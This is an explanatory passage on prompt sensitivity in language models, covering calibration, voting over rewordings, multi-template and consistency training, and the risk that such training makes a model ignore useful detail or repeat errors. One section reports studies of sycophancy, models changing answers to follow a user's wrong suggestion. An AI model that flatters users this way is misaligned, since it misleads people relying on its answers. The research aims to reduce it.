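A program can rewrite a question into a standard form before the model sees it. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Fu and colleagues, who trained a small model to rephrase questions in ways that a larger model handles well. Accuracy improved on general questions, common sense and mathematics. For steadier answers, though, the rewriter must also turn different versions of a question into the same wording. The rewriter is itself a language model, so a typo may change its output. It can also drop an important detail, such as the word "chihuahua" in a question about a dose.

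### Calibration

Some prompts push a model towards one answer whatever the question is. Calibration estimates this push and subtracts it. One version gives the model an empty input such as "N/A" and records which answer it prefers. Another, Batch Calibration, averages over a batch of real questions. If $P(c\mid x_i)$ is the probability of answer $c$ to question $i$ and the batch has $B$ questions, the calibrated answer is

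$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_c\left[\ln P(c\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\ln P(c\mid x_j)\right]$$

Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 2, 1, −1 and −2 on four questions, so the model answers yes, yes, no, no. A new template adds 1.5 to every lead, which changes the third answer to "yes". The average lead is now 1.5, and subtracting it from each lead restores the original answers.

Batch Calibration treats a high average lead for "yes" as bias, even when "yes" is the right answer to most of the questions. Suppose "yes" is right for nine questions out of ten, with leads of 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and "no" is right for the tenth, where "yes" has a lead of −2. The model gets all ten right. Batch Calibration then subtracts the average lead of 1.4, and the four answers with a lead of 1 become wrong.

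Calibration also can't correct a template that helps some questions and harms others. Sadrieh's thesis identified this uneven effect as the larger source of variability on individual examples.

### Voting over several wordings

A program can also ask the question in several wordings and choose the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question, suppose each of $V$ wordings has the same independent chance $p$ of producing the right answer, and $V$ is odd. The majority is then right with probability

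$$P_{\text{vote}}=\sum_{k=(V+1)/2}^{V}\binom{V}{k}p^k(1-p)^{V-k}$$

The table applies this formula with five wordings to an invented set of 100 questions.

| Questions | Number | Right with one wording | Right with a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| Usually right | 10 | 80% | 94% |
| Usually wrong | 10 | 30% | 16% |
| Always wrong | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 81% | 81% |

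Voting leaves the accuracy unchanged because it helps the questions that the model usually gets right and harms those it usually gets wrong. The answers do become steadier. The chance that one user gets a right answer and another gets a wrong one to the same question falls from 7.4% to 3.8% on average. Voting makes a model more accurate only if its unstable answers are mostly right. (When there are more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, because the wrong votes may be split.)

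Voting cannot correct an error that all the wordings share. Such an error can arise because the model has learned something false or because the rewordings have a common flaw. For example, if a patient misspells a drug's name and the rewriting model mistakes it for another drug, all five versions will be about the wrong drug. Partly shared errors also make voting less effective than expected from the formula.

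Asking a question in five wordings costs about five times as much as asking it once. If an answer costs 1 cent, a service with 10,000 requests a day would pay $500 a day instead of $100, plus the cost of writing the rewordings. It can save some of this by stopping as soon as three answers agree, since any remaining answers can't change the majority.

Voting also works only if a program can count the answers. Another model has to compare longer texts, and its judgement may depend on how its own instructions are worded. An agent would have to vote on a planned action before carrying it out.

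### Five methods on the same tasks

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods under the same conditions, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They changed only the prompt's layout, much as FormatSpread does, and measured the spread over ten layouts per task. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

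| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Averaging probabilities over layouts | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Another method penalizes answers whose probability changes when random words in the prompt are replaced. It had the worst average rank of the five methods compared, including the baseline.

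Averaging probabilities lowered accuracy because one bad layout can outweigh several good ones. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 55% under four layouts and 5% under a fifth, the average is 45%, so the wrong answer is chosen. A majority vote would have chosen the right answer by four votes to one.

For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues therefore used majority voting, which does not need the probabilities. Over ten tasks, it reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for both models, much as in the invented example. Without any of these methods, the spread on the same tasks was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen2.5 7B. Choosing a stronger model thus reduced the spread more than voting did, although the spread of the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points on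 some tasks.

Batch Calibration did best when the categories were balanced. When the researchers removed examples until the most common category made up 90% of each task, Batch Calibration's average rank among the five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the baseline's 2.7. A developer who doesn't know how common each answer will be should therefore be careful with it.

In this comparison, written answers were also less steady than answers chosen by comparing option probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with probabilities. However, a written answer had to match the expected text exactly after some clean-up, so the scoring may explain some of this difference.

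### Training on many wordings

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. It is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.11 when it is 90%. To train on many wordings, developers write each labelled example in $V$ templates and average the loss over them:

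$$L=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln P(y\mid x_v)$$

Here $x_v$ is the question in template $v$, and $y$ is the right answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with other types of tasks. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 1.

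Using many templates instead of one raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. The 8-billion-parameter models gained less, and Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse under its worst template with several of the methods. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57% of the average score. In his thesis, Sadrieh found that each additional template helped less than the one before, and that training on any single template worked less well than training on all of them.

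Models learn from batches of examples, so developers must also decide which templates to combine in a batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik got the most reliable gains under the worst template by using only one template per batch. In the thesis, mixing everything at random gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. Putting all the versions of an example in the same batch gave worse results in both works.

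Their explanation is that the templates produce conflicting updates. The gradient of the loss shows in which direction to change each parameter, and on 57 to 64% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions. That is less conflict than chance would produce, since five random directions would conflict on 94% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size, which is better evidence that the conflict does some harm.

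Sadrieh developed two methods to reduce this cancellation. Prompt-TIES sets the smallest fifth of the values in each template's gradient to zero. Then, for each parameter, it checks whether the positive or negative values have the larger total and averages only those. If five templates give a parameter the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, ordinary training uses their average, 0.1, while Prompt-TIES uses the average of the positive values, 0.3. Prompt-DARE sets values to zero at random instead of choosing the smallest.

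On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variance across wordings on individual examples. Llama 3.2 1B lost some accuracy, while Qwen3 0.6B had its best accuracy with these methods. The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

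Sadrieh measured this variance only on examples that the model answers correctly under at least one template, so that consistently wrong answers would not count as robustness. But the trained model determines which examples qualify. If training turns an answer that was right half the time into one that is always wrong, the example drops out of the calculation and the average improves. Choosing a fixed set of examples with the model from before training would avoid this.

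### Penalizing differences between wordings

Consistency training trains a model to respond alike to prompts that differ only in ways that should not matter. In a method called PPCL, developers take a labelled question in two wordings and add a penalty when the model's probabilities differ:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(x_1)+L_{\text{CE}}(x_2)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_1,p_2)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the possible outputs under each wording, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, compares both sets of probabilities with their average, $m$:

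$$\text{JS}(p_1,p_2)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(p_1\Vert m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(p_2\Vert m),\qquad \text{KL}(p\Vert m)=\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{m(c)}$$

If "lentils" has a probability of 90% under one wording and 50% under the other, and "rice" has the rest, the divergence is about 0.10. If "rice" has 90% under both, the divergence is 0, although the correct answer is "lentils". Only the cross-entropy terms, which require the correct labels, train the model to favour "lentils".

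Another method, CoIN, works on the model's internal states. Each group of training examples contains two questions with different answers, each written in two templates. If $h$ is the state for one version of the first question, $h^+$ the state for its other version and $h^-$ the state for either version of the second question, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{CoIN}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{h^-}e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}}$$

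Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls when the states for two versions of one question become more similar and when the states for different questions become less similar.

In Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, neither CoIN nor PPCL reliably beat plain training on many templates. CoIN had the best average score on Qwen3 8B, and PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B when a program compared the probabilities of the possible answers. In the other cases, a simpler method did as well or better. Seleznyov and colleagues also tested a penalty like PPCL's, which led to lower accuracy and a larger spread than training on varied layouts without the penalty.

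PPCL seems to improve consistency only on familiar kinds of task. On new examples of the training tasks, it made the two Llama models' probabilities more similar across rephrasings than any other method did, but it lost this advantage on new kinds of task. Training on many templates had already reduced the divergence two- to fivefold, so little remained for PPCL's penalty to reduce.

CoIN had a different problem. Its training applied the loss to the model's internal state after the answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the states for different questions were clearly separated at that point, but barely separated at the end of the prompt, before the answer. The two questions in each group always had different answers, so the model could reduce the loss by representing only the answer it had just read.

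Sadrieh then applied CoIN's loss at the end of the prompt instead. The states there became much better separated in both small models, but the answers did not become steadier, and Qwen3 0.6B's score fell by 4.4 points. Swapping a state from one wording into another had brought the answers closer together, so the states do affect the answers. But training a model to make the states similar, at least in this way, did not have the same effect.

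### Fine-tuning with a single instruction

Many developers fine-tune a model for one task with a single fixed instruction. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested whether this makes the model steadier when the instruction is reworded. Choi trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using either a short or a detailed instruction for each model, then tested each one with ten other wordings. The table shows the standard deviation across those wordings of a ranking score between 0 and 1.

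| Model | Before training | Short instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Training reduced the variation by 54 to 71% in the two smaller models. The largest model was steadier before training than the 4-billion-parameter model was afterwards. Its changes after training were not statistically significant, but the difference between the effects of the two training instructions was. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, produced a similar result. Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral 7B showed none. It is therefore too early to conclude that short instructions are better for training.

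These reductions look much better than the results of fine-tuning on varied layouts, where only one model in eight improved, but the baselines differ. Seleznyov and colleagues compared their trained models with prompts that contained two worked examples, which may already have steadied the answers. Choi's instructions had no examples, so there was more room for improvement, especially in the small models.

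On a second task, matching products to searches, whether training reduced the variation depended on the scoring method. When Qwen3 8B wrote its answer, the variation appeared to rise after training, from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, it fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. The model used a valid label in 99.8% of its written answers, so formatting errors don't explain the difference.

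### Training towards the model's own majority

The training methods described so far need correct answers. Flip-Flop Consistency, a method from Hejabi and colleagues, uses the model's own majority answer instead. The model answers 4 to 15 wordings of each unlabelled question. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, $c^*$, that answer becomes the training target. Otherwise, the method skips the question.

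The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy of the majority answer, averaged over all the wordings:

$$L_{\text{majority}}=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln P(c^*\mid x_v)$$

The method adds two terms. It picks the wordings that produced the majority answer with the largest lead and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to make their probabilities more alike. It then pulls the other wordings towards the average of this confident group, $\bar q_T$, with the term

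$$L_{\text{flip}}=\frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{KL}(q_s\Vert\bar q_T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of other wordings, $q_s$ is the model's output probabilities under wording $s$, and the weight $w$ grows with the gap in confidence between the two groups.

On 11 datasets, the method raised the agreement between wordings in Qwen2.5 3B by an average of 11.6 percentage points and its F1 score by 8.9 points. The first term alone raised them by 11.7 and 8.4 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from the majority answers. The results on Llama 3.2 3B were similar. An older method that pulls all the wordings towards their average slightly reduced agreement, perhaps because it gives bad wordings as much influence as good ones.

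The gains also carried over to new material. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, its F1 score improved in 74 of 80 combinations. In most cases it also did better on wordings they had left out of training.

### When steadiness comes from ignoring information

The easiest way to make a model give the same answer to two prompts is to make it ignore their differences. This is the right solution for a typo, but not for a detail that should affect the answer.

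Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore a user's opinion about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Adding an opinion is not harmless rephrasing, but the training works the same way. In Bias-augmented Consistency Training, or BCT, the model first answers the question without the opinion. It then learns to give its own earlier answer, $y_{\text{clean}}$, when the opinion is there:

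$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\ln P(y_{\text{clean}}\mid x_{\text{opinion}})$$

Activation Consistency Training, or ACT, matches the internal states instead. It reduces the average squared distance between the states for the two prompts, at the tokens that both have in common after the opinion. The states for the plain question come from the original model and stay fixed:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\operatorname{Mean}_{t,l}\left\lVert h_{t,l}(x_{\text{opinion}})-h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2$$

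Here $t$ is the token's position and $l$ is the layer. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in models from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after ACT. Training on older answers from GPT-3.5 worked less well overall than training on the model's own answers.

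The suggested answers were wrong in both training and testing, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have done best. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this with suggestions that were sometimes right. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods, one that matches attention patterns and one that rewards the model for choosing the suggested answer about as often as it would without the suggestion.

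To measure the benefit, they took questions that the model gets right by itself and counted how often a wrong suggestion changed its answer to the suggested one. To measure the cost, they took questions that it gets wrong by itself and counted how often a correct suggestion led to the right answer. They then compared how far the two rates fell after training:

$$r=\frac{\text{fall in following correct suggestions}}{\text{fall in following wrong suggestions}}$$

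If training lowers the success rate of wrong suggestions from 60% to 20% and that of correct ones from 70% to 30%, $r$ is 1 because both fall by 40 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if $r$ is at most 0.5 and the training clearly reduces the influence of wrong suggestions. They found $r$ values between 1.10 and 1.36, except for BCT on Llama, where $r$ was 3.55 because BCT barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions.

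These two rates come from different questions, so the researchers also tested correct and wrong suggestions on the same questions, all of which the model got wrong without a suggestion. Before training, the model followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, it followed both far less often, and the two drops differed by no more than 7 percentage points.

Some loss was unavoidable, because "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence that the user is right. A model can tell whether the user is right only if it knows enough to recognize the right answer when someone suggests it. The result shows that the training doesn't teach the model to judge what it is told, but it doesn't prove that these methods would also make a model ignore evidence such as a symptom or a measurement.

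This happens because ignoring the suggestion minimizes all of the loss functions, even when the suggestion is correct. The suggestion was correct for 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but Gemma's own answer was wrong for 144 of these. Because BCT used Gemma's own answers as targets, it trained the model to reject the correct suggestion in favour of a wrong answer on those 144 questions.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to repair BCT by using the correct labels. They kept the model's answer as the target where it was right, replaced it where it was wrong and the suggestion was correct, and left out the remaining questions. For Gemma, this lowered $r$ only from 1.26 to 1.06 and made the model less resistant to wrong suggestions. They describe a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues, who used suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded the model for right answers whether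 the suggestion was right or wrong. Those models kept their performance when the suggestion was correct.

### Testing with pairs that should get different answers

As with opinion questions, harmless rephrasings alone cannot reveal this problem. A test also needs pairs of prompts in which a small change should alter the answer:

- "Which of these foods has the most protein?" and "Which of these foods has the least protein?"
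- "How much of this medicine can I give my chihuahua?" and the same question about a Great Dane.
- "What will it cost to check three bags?" and the same question about two bags.

The changes should be about as small as the harmless ones, since a model may respond to a rewritten paragraph but not to a single changed word. They should also appear in different parts of the prompt. In the study of suggestions, ACT worked well when the suggestion came before the answer options, as in training, but when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of its influence.

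Developers can then report two numbers: the share of harmless pairs that get the same answer, and the share of changed pairs in which both answers are right. Suppose two ways of training a model produce these results:

| | Same answer to harmless pairs | Both right on changed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 80% |
| Method A | 97% | 82% |
| Method B | 97% | 55% |

A test that only rephrases questions would give both methods the same score, even though method B has made the model less useful. For a changed pair, the test should check that both answers are correct as well as different, because one or both could still be wrong.

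The same pairs can show whether a rewriting or voting system loses information. If four out of five rewordings replace "chihuahua" with "dog", the answer to the only version that keeps the important detail is outvoted.

### How an error can become permanent

Training towards the majority answer can also make a model more consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers "rice" to the protein question under three of five wordings and "lentils", the correct answer, under the other two. Flip-Flop Consistency would train it to say "rice" under all five. A user's chance of getting the right answer would then fall from 40% to almost zero.

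With Qwen2.5 3B, at least 93.9% of the questions had a majority answer, but those answers had an F1 score of only 59.5 out of 100. The table shows results for some of Hejabi and colleagues' datasets. Agreement is the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer.

| Dataset and model | Agreement before and after | F1 score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (story endings), Llama | 80.7 → 96.1 | 65.0 → 94.2 |
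| ANLI R1 (whether one text follows from another), Qwen | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to), Llama | 80.9 → 98.9 | 52.2 → 66.8 |
| ANLI R3 (a harder version of R1), Llama | 45.1 → 65.7 | 29.0 → 31.4 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice), Qwen | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

The method worked very well on StoryCloze. On WinoGrande, Llama became more accurate but also gave nearly the same answers under every wording, so it repeated most of its remaining errors whatever the wording. On ANLI R3, agreement rose by about 21 points, but the F1 score rose by only 2. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar result from Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

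A developer can reduce this risk by having people check a few hundred majority answers before training, separately for each kind of question. On WiC, such a check would have shown that the majority answer was unreliable. Requiring four votes out of five instead of three would exclude many doubtful answers, but not those the model gets wrong under every wording.

Voting at the time of use is safer than training towards the majority in one respect, because the operator can still see how the votes split. If they split three to two, the answer is uncertain and the operator can send the question to a person. After such training, the model may give the same wrong answer all five times, and rephrasing the question would no longer reveal a problem.
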